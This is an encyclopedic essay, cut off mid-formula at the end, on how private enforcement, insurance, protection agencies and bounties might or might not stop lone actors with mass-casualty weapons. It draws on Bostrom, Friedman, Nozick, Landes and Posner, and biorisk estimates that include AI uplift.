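# Private enforcement and polycentric governance of dangerous technologies

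## The problem of a single actor who can kill many people

Private enforcement and polycentric governance are two ways of controlling dangerous activities without relying entirely on one central government. In private enforcement, firms, insurers, associations or individuals detect, prevent or punish harmful acts in place of state officials. For example, an insurer may inspect a chemical plant before selling it a policy, or a laboratory supplier may turn away a suspicious customer. Polycentric governance is a broader arrangement in which many overlapping authorities, public or private, make and enforce rules, and none commands all the others. Most industries operate under some mixture of the two.

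Much of private enforcement developed around fires and industrial accidents, where people rarely intend the harm they cause. Mass-casualty misuse is a different problem because it is the deliberate use of a technology to kill or injure large numbers of people. A single-actor capability is a means of mass harm that one person or a small group could use without a state's help. Nuclear weapons have never become one, because only states have managed to build them. Engineered pathogens might, and AI systems that teach laboratory skills or help to plan an attack could bring that closer.

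### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagines a bomb that anyone could make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a weapon from that idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that it had required only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

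Bostrom imagines a history in which Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret but cannot persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. If the American government closes the physics departments, the dismissed students will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. Scientists abroad will make the discovery on their own. Nor can a government confiscate all the glass in a country. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors do without electricity or glass and live with informers and frequent police raids.

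In the real world, an individual can't easily build a nuclear weapon because fissile material is hard to obtain. The energy itself is inexpensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal in energy to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000. Nobody could have known before the research that fissile material would be the obstacle.

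Bostrom generalises the story into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

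The default condition is roughly the present one, and Bostrom gives it three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means finding and stopping an attack before it happens. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems that touch vital national interests.
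3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

In Bostrom's typology of vulnerabilities, Type-1 is the one that matters for single actors. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, a few people make devastation extremely likely. Some other types arise from the incentives of states, or from millions of people each doing a little damage. A technology that is harder to use can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

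Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make civilizational devastation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. We can examine private enforcement without settling which is closer to the truth, because a weapon that let one person kill a hundred thousand people would be a single-actor capability even though it would fall far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

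### Why punishment is not enough

Most law enforcement happens after a crime has been committed. In the simplest model of deterrence, a person refrains from a crime when the gain is smaller than the probability of capture multiplied by the severity of the penalty. A state that catches few offenders can therefore compensate, up to a point, with heavier sentences. It can also live with the crimes that still happen, as every state lives with some murders.

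An undeterrable actor is someone who would cause mass harm even if capture or death were certain. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual". Raising the probability of capture therefore does not deter them, and a society cannot tolerate even an occasional failure to stop them when one failure may destroy a city.

Some people who might misuse a weapon of this kind can be deterred. Bostrom lists motives including ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity. The threat of prison should still influence an extortionist, who presumably wants to survive and spend the money. Deterrence therefore reduces the number of potential attackers, but the rest must be stopped before they attack. Bostrom concludes that a general capacity to do this would require nearly universal surveillance.

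Much of private enforcement works by taking something from the offender afterwards, such as damages, fines, trade body membership or insurance cover. This won't deter someone who expects to die, and an attacker who survives will almost certainly be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award. To work against people who can't be deterred, private enforcement has to act before the attack or through someone else.

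### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that attackers make n attempts and that the defence stops each one with probability s. The chance that it stops all of them is s multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − s^n

In a hypothetical world of 8 billion people, if one person in a million is willing to kill on a vast scale, there are 8,000 such people. The proportion comes from Bostrom, who thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this and could not be deterred, but offered no data. If 1 per cent of the 8,000 have the skill and try, there are 80 attempts. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts leaves about a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and one that stops 99.9 per cent leaves about an 8 per cent chance. To reduce the chance to 1 per cent, the defence could miss only about one attempt in 8,000.

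| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 80 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |

*Chance that at least one attempt succeeds*

When the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is small, it is close to n(1 − s), the number of attempts times the share that gets through. In that range, halving the number of attempts lowers the probability about as much as halving the share that gets through. When n(1 − s) is well above one, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed, and halving either factor does little to change that.

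*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, by the physician John Sotos (2017), uses a similar formula that includes time. If E people hold the means to end civilisation and each has a chance P of using it in any year, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median survival is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For E, Sotos counted roughly 180,000 scientists who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. A yearly chance of one in ten million for each of them gives a median of about 39 years, and one in a hundred million gives about 390. The head count is a poor proxy, since writing five papers on genetics does not show that someone could build a working weapon. But the model shows how a small risk accumulates when it recurs every year.

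Both formulas treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts would probably be neither. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that terrorist methods come in waves and that publicity may inspire copycats, so one attempt can lead to more. If attackers share a trick that defeats the defence, many of them may succeed. A foiled plot can make later attempts less likely to succeed by putting everyone on guard.

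Differences in skill between attackers make at least one success more likely, even if the defence's average success rate stays the same. Suppose the defence is sure to stop 79 of the 80 attempts but has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the last, which is made by an exceptionally able attacker. The average is still 99 per cent, but the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 55 to 80 per cent. Sotos says that any spread around the average has this effect. That is true of differences between attackers, but uncertainty about a rate they all share has the opposite effect. If the defence is equally likely to be perfect or to have a 98 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the average is again 99 per cent, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 40 per cent.

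Attempts can also fail even when nobody intervenes. If only a fraction f of unopposed attempts would work, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f(1 − s))^n. With f at one in ten, 80 attempts against a 99 per cent defence have an 8 per cent chance of at least one success, the same result as a tenfold improvement in policing. Technical difficulty has so far done much to keep attempts from succeeding.

Eighty attempts may be far too many. Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, modelled attacks with engineered viruses by individuals or groups of up to five. His central estimates imply that a capable individual or group attempts such an attack about once a century, and that a release has roughly a one in five chance of causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. After simulating the uncertainties, he puts the risk of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year, with a range from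 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.15 per cent, the risk over fifty years would be about 7 per cent. If AI enabled a further tenth of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus like influenza, and also helped attackers to plan, he estimates that the yearly risk without new safeguards would rise to about 1 per cent, or some 40 per cent over fifty years.

### The weakest link

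The number s covers many separate defenders, and an attacker may need only one of them to fail. That would be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) gave the idea its standard form by comparing three ways in which people's efforts can combine into a shared good. Under the usual assumption, the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest effort anyone makes, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue the same prize and one success benefits everyone.

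Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short of the efficient level by less under the weakest-link rule, and by more under the best-shot rule, than when efforts add up. A ring of dykes around a low island illustrates the weakest-link case. An owner who builds lower than his neighbours floods his own land along with theirs, so he gains little by leaving the work to them.

That reasoning assumes every owner wants dry land, so it applies less well to dangerous technologies, where some actors may see little reason to take precautions. A company that sells to anybody keeps the revenue while strangers bear nearly all the risk. A government may doubt that the threat exists. Either can be a non-participant (a firm, person or country that stays outside a voluntary arrangement), and under the weakest-link rule one non-participant can undo everyone else's efforts. Bostrom similarly argues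 that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger every other, however well it was governed otherwise.

How closely a real defence follows the rule depends on how freely the attacker can search. Suppose 90 of 100 suppliers check their customers perfectly and the other ten don't check at all. An attacker who approaches one supplier at random has a one in ten chance of finding a careless one. If he approaches ten, his chance rises to about two in three. But if the first supplier to refuse him warns the other 99 or calls the police, his search may end there. So whether defenders share warnings can matter as much as how carefully each one checks.

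### How little anyone knows about the attackers

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that its inputs are unknown. Even the number of people with the necessary skill is in dispute. Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives two specialists' estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with industry included. Michael Montague, who set stricter conditions on equipment and unsupervised access, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Righetti's worldwide estimate is 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

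Willingness is even harder to measure. Righetti's central guess is that, among biology PhDs with laboratory training who could carry out such an attack, 0.3 per million would try each year. His guess for other science and engineering graduates is about a tenth of that rate. The forecasts he collected from specialists and experienced forecasters span several orders of magnitude. Public records don't resolve this uncertainty because they omit plots that police quietly foiled or plotters abandoned. For the poison ricin, public sources list around one American incident every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

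These figures do not test Bostrom's one in a million, because Righetti estimated how many capable people would attempt something difficult in a given year, while Bostrom imagined how many people would use a weapon if doing so were already easy.

The historical record is thin, and people interpret it differently. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Olvera thinks there have been so few because germs make bad weapons. Attackers cannot aim or time them, and a bomb or a gun serves almost any practical purpose better. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism as a threat to humanity's survival, put more weight on ability. According to them, several violent groups have wanted to do existential harm but were far from capable of it. The Japanese cult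 Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people.

Making attacks easier would add few attempts if attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to commit them, but it would add more if they are rare because the people who want to commit them cannot. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears the second possibility, and has written that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Transformer also describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, and those helped by an AI model from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. Olvera's argument also has a gap, because it applies to people with practical aims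 and not to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, who does not need a weapon that can be aimed.

The number of willing people can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that the debate has paid little attention to who the apocalyptic residual are and what made them so. He suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises many of them, in which case heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to contain. His evidence is mostly a character in a novel, so this is only a hypothesis, but it identifies a way for a defence to raise s and n together.

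Ćirković would put effort into deradicalisation. Bostrom expects little from it, and estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, the number of willing people needed for disaster could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, and a halving covers only about a third of one power of ten. This reasoning applies to unknown inventions. For a known technology with few expected attempts, the risk is approximately n(1 − s), so halving the number of people who try nearly halves the risk.

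### Where protection can act

A society can act on the attacker, the attacker's suppliers, or the damage. Acting on the attacker means deterring or dissuading people, which lowers n, or finding and arresting them in time, which raises s. This approach is weak because someone has to identify the dangerous person, who may have given no sign.

Acting on suppliers avoids some of that difficulty. A gatekeeper is a supplier that can refuse to provide a product an attacker needs, such as a maker of synthetic DNA or the developer of a powerful AI model. Gatekeepers are mostly firms with assets, customers and a reputation, so lawsuits and insurance terms may well influence them even when the attacker can't be deterred. This makes them the most natural target for private enforcement. The approach fails when the ingredients are available everywhere, as glass and metal are in Bostrom's story, and any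 non-participant who sells the same product can undermine it. It then needs a backstop, a public power or public money that takes over when a private arrangement fails.

Limiting the damage reduces the number of people a successful attack kills but does not change 1 − s^n. Bostrom's examples include monitoring for outbreaks and better air filtration, and vaccines are another such measure. These measures work even against an attacker nobody noticed. Some follow Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, since one good vaccine can serve the whole world, and voluntary effort falls furthest short under that rule. How well they work depends on the weapon, because an epidemic takes weeks to spread and leaves time to respond, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves almost none.

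## Private protection agencies and weapons of mass destruction

Private enforcement could in principle replace the state, with people buying policing, courts and even law from firms. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1989) described in detail how such a society, which he called anarcho-capitalist, might work. Most of his examples are ordinary crimes such as theft. A bomb or a pathogen in a private house is a harder case, because its owner may have harmed nobody yet and may need to use it only once.

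### How a market could supply law

People in Friedman's society would hire protection agencies. An agency might install locks and alarms, patrol the streets, track down criminals after a crime or insure its clients against losses. In Friedman's example, an agency's camera photographs a man carrying off a client's television. The agency asks him to return it and pay ten dollars for the trouble. He refuses, saying that his own agency will defend him if anyone breaks into his house.

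The two agencies could fight over the television, but both would lose money, whoever won. They might have to pay their staff more for the danger and raise their prices, which could drive customers to a rival. Friedman expects them to go to a private arbitrator instead. If the arbitrator finds the man guilty, his agency lets the other one collect the television. If the arbitrator finds him innocent, the accusing agency compensates him and his agency for their time.

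Each pair of experienced agencies would agree in advance on a court to arbitrate cases between their clients. Courts would compete by offering prompt, honest judgments under laws that people liked. Agencies could also pay each other to accept a particular law. In one of Friedman's examples, a court that uses the death penalty is worth $20,000 a year to one agency's clients, while avoiding such a court is worth $40,000 a year to another's. If the second agency pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty, both agencies and both sets of clients can benefit.

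The law therefore tends to favour whichever side would pay more. Murder would stay illegal because a victim values his life more than the murderer values killing him. An agency that defended murderers would have to fight all the other agencies, because none of them would accept its courts.

Friedman thinks customers would choose law more carefully than voters do. Voters usually have little reason to study the candidates, because they get whoever the majority picks, whereas a customer gets the agency he chooses. Good law would then be what economists call a private good, because the person who pays for it also receives the benefit.

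### The hard problem

By contrast, nobody can provide a public good to some members of a group without providing it to all of them. Friedman's example is a dam that would protect every farmer in a valley from floods. Each farmer may refuse to pay, hoping the others will, and then nobody builds the dam, even if it is worth more than it costs. A builder could offer a contract that takes effect only if every farmer signs, but some would pretend not to mind floods to pay less.

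Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem" because it is a public good for a whole country. A system that shoots down missiles far from their targets protects people whether or not they have paid for it. New Yorkers who had paid could not ignore an attack on Philadelphia, since the fallout might blow their way. A contract that needed every citizen's signature would fail if one secret supporter of the enemy refused to sign. An insurer could not pay for the defence out of its premiums either, because its customers would move to a cheaper insurer and be just as safe.

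Friedman suggests some ways to fund national defence voluntarily, including charity, endowed local organisations that contract with one another, and a sense of obligation like the one that makes people tip. But by his figures, Americans left only about $2 billion a year in tips around 1970, while he put the cost of a minimal national defence at $20 billion to $40 billion. He does not claim that voluntary payment would be enough. If it fell short, he would keep tax-funded defence, though he would still regard the government running it as "a criminal organization".

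Friedman was writing about foreign states, but the same difficulty arises with a private attacker who has a contagious pathogen. Whoever stops him protects everyone, including those who paid nothing. The bidding argument gives good reason to think that nearly everyone would want a law against mass murder, but it does not show who would pay to enforce it. The argument also concerns people who have already killed or tried to, and libertarians disagree about whether anyone may act against a person who merely keeps the weapon.

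### Whether owning the weapon is itself a wrong

The economist Murray Rothbard (1963) argues in *War, Peace, and the State* that some weapons are illegitimate in themselves, because a person may use violence only against an aggressor. A theft victim may use force to recover his property, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop the thief. In Rothbard's view, a rifle or a bow can hit the aggressor alone, but nobody can use nuclear weapons without murdering innocent people nearby, and even threatening to use them is wrong. He concludes that "their very existence must be condemned". He also lists germ warfare among the modern weapons of mass murder, and allows an exception only for the very rare case of a vast area inhabited entirely by criminals.

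Rothbard's main target was war between states, and he said little about how anyone would disarm a private owner. Under his rule, Jones may accept donations and volunteers to help him catch Smith, but he may not take other people's money or conscript them. A search for a hidden bomb would therefore have to rely on voluntary funds, however many lives were at stake.

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Walter and Matthew Block (2000) turn Rothbard's argument into a general test of whether an owner could use a weapon purely in defence, without harming bystanders. The answer depends on how many people live nearby. If a thousand people were spread evenly over Jupiter, each could keep an atomic bomb in the basement, because the blast would reach only an attacker or the owner's own land. In a city on Earth, nobody could use the bomb purely in defence, so a court may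 ban it before anyone sets it off. In a world as crowded as a packed telephone box, even a pistol might fail the test.

A contagious pathogen fits this scheme badly. Keeping a bomb far from people makes it safer, but an epidemic that starts in a remote cabin can reach a city with the first traveller. More seriously, Block and Block exempt dangerous things that are not weapons, such as aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. The same vial could be a research sample or a weapon depending on its owner's intentions, which nobody else can see. If people disagree about what an object is, Block and Block would go by what a reasonable person or the threatened neighbours believe rather than the owner's word. This test works for an armed bomb, which hardly anyone would mistake for something else, but it gives little guidance about a freezer full of viruses.

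They also admit that they cannot say when a set of parts becomes a weapon. A bomb whose trigger is a mile away is still dangerous, since a determined owner can fetch the trigger. But a ban on storing any component would cover even copper and zinc. They leave such cases to context and the judgment of a reasonable person.

Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, reject the whole approach. In their view, only acts can violate rights, and possession is a condition, not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but it isn't an imminent attack, so it gives nobody a right of self-defence. They also object that a rule based on the neighbours' fear would let someone frightened of the rifle next door demand its removal.

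Walter Block answered in 2023 that a kidnapper who keeps his captive in the basement is plainly still committing a crime, even though the abduction is over, and that an atomic bomb in a city basement is a clear and present danger. Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, say that the kidnapper's wrongful act was locking the victim up, and that Block assumes the bomb is a threat without proving it. The kidnapping comparison is weak, because the kidnapper began with a wrong and someone who bought his materials honestly did not. But requiring an imminent attack before anyone may intervene would be disastrous with someone who cannot be deterred, because it may be too late to stop him by the time he reaches for the switch or opens the vial.

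### How much risk a person may impose

Fegley and Dominiak would leave restrictions to property owners. A landlord can forbid weapons in a lease, and a community can make its members agree not to keep them. Without such an agreement, they argue, possession violates nobody's rights. They add that someone who kept a bomb on empty land before anyone else arrived could keep it, because the newcomers chose to settle within its range.

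Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* puts the burden on the person building the weapon. The article responds to the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who imagined a scientist building an atomic bomb in his garage. It assumes the bomb is as risky as Freiman thinks and argues that the scientist would therefore have to live far enough away that an accident could hurt no one else, or buy permission from everyone it might hurt.

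The owner of a pathogen that could spread worldwide cannot avoid endangering others by moving somewhere remote, or claim that he was there before everyone else. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether he needs permission or his neighbours need a prior agreement to stop him. If he needs permission, one refusal among 8 billion people amounts to a ban. If they need a prior agreement, everyone on Earth has to rely on a contract that he may never have signed.

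The rule that the owner needs permission could also ban almost everything else, because most activities put somebody at some risk. Friedman himself raises this difficulty with the example of a man who points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at someone. The target may surely knock the gun away, but Friedman asks what follows if the gun has a million chambers, or if the man is only taking off in an aeroplane that might crash into a house.

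The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, examined the problem at length. He defended a minimal state, but he began from a "state of nature" in which people have rights and there is no government. He sets out three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Ban it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
2. Allow it, provided that the person compensates anyone he actually harms.
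3. Allow it, provided that he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

Compensating only the people harmed is the cheapest system to run, and it suits many ordinary accidents. Nozick suggests that it could also cover deaths if people sold in advance the right to collect compensation for their own death. But those rights are worthless if the weapon's owner is judgment-proof or dead. Compensating everyone at risk would mean finding and paying everyone in the world, so the remaining option for weapons of this kind is a ban.

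Nozick cannot find a principled point at which a risk becomes large enough to ban. One possibility is to limit the expected harm to each person (its probability multiplied by its severity). But he sees no good way to set the limit, since believers in natural rights count even the theft of a penny as a violation. A per-person limit could also miss a danger spread thinly over everyone. For example, a laboratory might have a one in a million chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Few people would notice their own yearly risk of dying from it, which is one in ten million, but the expected number of deaths is 800 a year.

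Nozick notices a similar problem with small risks from many different people, which may be tolerable individually but frightening together. Somebody has to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to allow, as societies allow mining and railways. A state of nature has no central body with the ability or the right to decide this.

He also asks whether the people who become safer should compensate the person they stop. He takes the question seriously in the case of an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, because that person might never have hurt anyone and now has to pay for taxis. He thinks nobody owes anything to a man who wants to play Russian roulette with other people's lives, or to a manufacturer who wants to use a very dangerous process near people's homes. The owner of a bomb would presumably get nothing either. A virologist who loses a useful laboratory has a stronger claim,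 but the people who ought to pay her are again spread all over the world.

### People who never agreed

In *The Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy* (2021), the political theorist Carmen Pavel makes a more general objection to buying law from firms. If law binds only those who consent to it, the people most likely to break it can refuse. Customers might buy bodyguards without accepting any court, or accept a court and withdraw when it ruled against them. Agencies could write contracts against this, but enforcing those contracts would require yet another agreement. Pavel also doubts that the cost of fighting will keep agencies peaceful, because some customers may pay extra for an agency that helps them attack a religious or racial group they hate.

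She finds the same weakness in international law. States can sign a treaty and reject the court that would interpret it, as several have done with the Genocide Convention. The Philippines and Burundi left the International Criminal Court when it began examining killings in their countries.

Market anarchists reply that their theory never required the wrongdoer's consent to enforcement. Friedman argues that an agency may use force to defend its clients, even against people who have signed nothing, because any individual may do the same. A thief who leaves his agency during a trial loses his defender, but the victim's agency can still pursue the stolen goods. Market anarchists add that agencies that refused all arbitration would face constant, expensive fights, and that sensible people would avoid doing business with their clients.

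This answer works well for theft but less well for a weapon that nobody has used. The agency can act only after someone's rights have been violated, and Block and his critics disagree about whether possession is a violation. The answer also assumes that the victims' side can win. Friedman himself describes how an invading state could destroy one community with a nuclear weapon and then collect tribute from the rest. A private owner with several bombs could do the same to protection agencies. An undeterrable actor would not care about higher fees or losing business partners.

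### Who would find the weapon

Even if everyone agreed that they had a right to take the weapon away, that right would be of little use against an owner who kept the weapon secret, because preventive policing depends mostly on information.

Friedman's agencies would have less power to get that information than a modern state has. They would have only the rights of private individuals, so an agency that arrested the wrong person would owe damages. He contrasts this with American police, who can avoid liability by showing that they had reason to suspect the person. He considers this legal protection dangerous, citing a 1969 Chicago police raid that killed two members of the Black Panther Party. The officials responsible were charged with obstructing justice, not murder, and were acquitted. He also counts the power to compel witnesses among the special rights of governments, so a private agency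 could only ask a laboratory supplier for its sales records.

In a later essay that Block and Block quote, Rothbard says that people should do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, and that guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. If a search had to meet the same standard as a conviction, searchers could rarely look for a hidden bomb in a house, because the proof is usually inside.

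Contracts could avoid this problem in many cases. A landlord, insurer or residents' association could require inspections as a condition of a lease, policy or membership. But someone building a weapon of mass destruction would then have a reason to buy an isolated house, pay in cash and avoid joining any association. An agency would have to search such people by force, at its own risk.

The cost of mistakes could be high, because most suspicions would be wrong. If one in 100 of the tips an agency followed up was correct, and it paid $50,000 to each person it searched wrongly, it would pay about $5 million in damages for every weapon it found. But if each weapon would otherwise have killed 1,000 people, and each life is valued at $5 million, finding it would be worth $5 billion, far more than the damages.

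Very little of that benefit would go to the agency's own customers. Friedman guesses that a country like the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than to three. With 10,000 agencies and the 200 million people he assumes, the average agency would have about 20,000 clients, or one in every 400,000 people alive today. If the weapon threatens everyone equally, the search is worth only $12,500 to those clients combined, and they would be foolish to pay $5 million for it. The present United States, with about 340 million people, would gain some $210 million and could sensibly pay for the whole search by itself.

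| Who pays for the search | Threat | Benefit to the payer's own people |
|---|---|---|
| Agency with 20,000 clients | Worldwide epidemic | $12,500 |
| United States government | Worldwide epidemic | about $210 million |
| One of 20 equal agencies in a city | Bomb in that city | $250 million |

*Value of preventing 1,000 deaths at $5 million each, when the search costs about $5 million*

Private agencies would therefore have a much stronger reason to look for a bomb in their own city than for a pathogen that could spread anywhere. They could agree to share the cost of looking for pathogens, but each would prefer to let the others pay, as with Friedman's dam. Fines on attackers could fund rewards for successful searches in ordinary cases, but not when the attacker is judgment-proof.

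### Agencies that cooperate and agencies that collude

Larger agencies, or a close alliance of small ones, would capture more of the benefit but would also be more dangerous to their customers. Friedman accepts that two or three agencies might combine and set themselves up as a government. He relies on a large number of agencies to prevent this, because if there are thousands, customers can hire one to protect them from another.

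The economist Tyler Cowen argued in "Law as a Public Good" that having many protection agencies may not prevent collusion. The economist Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, explains the argument by comparing the agencies to banks that issue credit cards. The banks compete for customers, but they all need the same payment network. Price-fixing usually fails because one firm cheats or a new firm enters the market, but a network can expel the cheat and refuse the newcomer. Protection agencies also need one another, to arbitrate disputes between their clients. Cowen reasons that if they can jointly punish an outlaw agency, they can jointly punish one that charges less than the agreed price. Their cartel would be a new state, since its members would hold most of the society's weapons.

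Caplan answers that the two punishments depend on different motives. Refusing to deal with an outlaw agency is a "self-interested boycott", because its clients may rob or kill you. Refusing to deal with a cheap but honest competitor is an "altruistic boycott", in which each firm gives up profitable business for the good of the industry. Only a strong network can make its members do that, and he expects the protection industry to be a weak one. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would seldom deal with one in Boston, and agencies could settle many disputes in pairs. An expelled agency could also still earn money from patrols and guarding. Caplan calls these points somewhat speculative, and he offers comparisons with other industries instead of evidence about protection agencies.

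Caplan's distinction suggests that agencies would struggle to control hidden weapons. They would gladly shun a known mass murderer, but they would be reluctant to inspect their own clients for pathogens, because inspections would annoy customers while nearly all the benefit went to other people. To make every agency inspect, the rest would have to boycott those that refused, including some that were otherwise honest and profitable to deal with. By Caplan's reasoning, that would take a strong network, and a network strong enough to impose inspections could probably also fix prices and shut out newcomers. He expects the network to be weak mainly because crime is local, but that reason doesn't apply to pandemics, which spread widely.

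## Lawsuits, fines and rewards as private enforcement

Private protection agencies would have little reason to search for a weapon that mostly threatens other agencies' clients, because their income comes from their own clients. An enforcer who kept the fine from every offender he caught would earn the same whoever the victims were. This would avoid the free-rider problem while leaving the laws and the courts to the state.

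### Catching offenders for profit

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that private individuals and firms investigate crimes, catch the offenders and prosecute them. These enforcers would keep the whole fine if they won a conviction and pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. Becker and Stigler thought this would reduce corruption, because a salaried policeman may accept a bribe much smaller than the fine, but an enforcer who expects to collect the fine himself has no reason to accept less than that.

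England had something similar for centuries. Parliament, towns and private firms paid bounties for convictions, the Crown split many fines with whoever had caught the offender, and there were no public prosecutors. England gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, argued that enforcers paid out of fines would enforce the law too much. Suppose an offence causes $1,000 of harm. A state that caught every offender could set the fine at $1,000. It could save on policing by catching one in ten and fining each of them $10,000, since the expected penalty would be the same. But each offender would then be worth $10,000 to a private enforcer, and competing firms would spend up to that amount on catching him. A firm with a monopoly would enforce less, because catching more offenders would deter others and so reduce its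 income, but Landes and Posner found that even a monopolist would enforce too much. They were comparing private enforcers with an ideal state, and did not claim that real police forces do better.

Private enforcers can also do too little. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that this happens when an offence is harmful enough. Private enforcers have to cover their costs from fines, but an offender's wealth limits what he can pay, and enforcement that deters nearly everyone leaves few people to fine. For example, suppose 1,000 people are considering an act that would do $10 million of harm each time, and each of them has $100,000. A $20 million programme that deterred 990 of them and caught the other ten would prevent $9.9 billion of harm but collect only $1 million, so no private firm would run it.

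Polinsky's result can hold even if some offenders cannot be deterred. It holds if there are few such offenders, if offenders have little money, or if the cost of catching people rises without limit as capture becomes certain. Would-be mass murderers probably meet the first two conditions. In such cases public enforcement is better even if it costs much more than private enforcement.

Private enforcers paid from fines might enforce a law against keeping dangerous pathogens too much against some violators and too little against others. Landes and Posner point out that most rules forbid more than their makers intended, and that public officials soften them by ignoring harmless violations. Enforcers paid from fines would have no reason to ignore these violations. They would pursue universities and companies with faulty paperwork, because such institutions are easy to find and able to pay, and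 ignore a penniless man with a secret laboratory.

### Dead offenders and unfinished crimes

An enforcer can collect little or nothing from an attacker who is dead or judgment-proof. Landes and Posner accept that most criminals cannot pay and that private enforcement of the criminal law would therefore need public bounties.

Private enforcement works well for car accidents and broken contracts because the victim knows he has suffered a loss and usually knows who caused it. Private enforcement is harder against a plot, because it has not yet hurt anyone and the plotter keeps it secret. Landes and Posner count attempted crimes among the hardest for private enforcers to handle.

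A legislature can make preparing a crime an offence with its own fine. But an enforcer who discovers a plan may still prefer to wait, because the completed crime usually carries a heavier penalty. Landes and Posner reply that an enforcer who waits risks a rival catching the criminal first. That risk offers some protection when several enforcers are following the same burglar, but not when only one knows about a pathogen.

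### Rewards from a third party

Someone other than the offender can pay the enforcer. Landes and Posner mention the bounties that were once common for dangerous animals, and say in a footnote that the parallel with law enforcement would be perfect if criminals could not be deterred. An animal has no money and does not know the law, so a bounty can work only by giving people a reason to hunt it. Polinsky writes that where private enforcers are cheaper than public ones, a government can get the best result from competing firms by paying them an amount different from the fine.

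Landes and Posner also work out how large a reward should be. Suppose getting something back is worth V to its owner, who offers a reward B, and p is the probability that he gets it back. The best reward makes p(V − B) as large as possible, which gives

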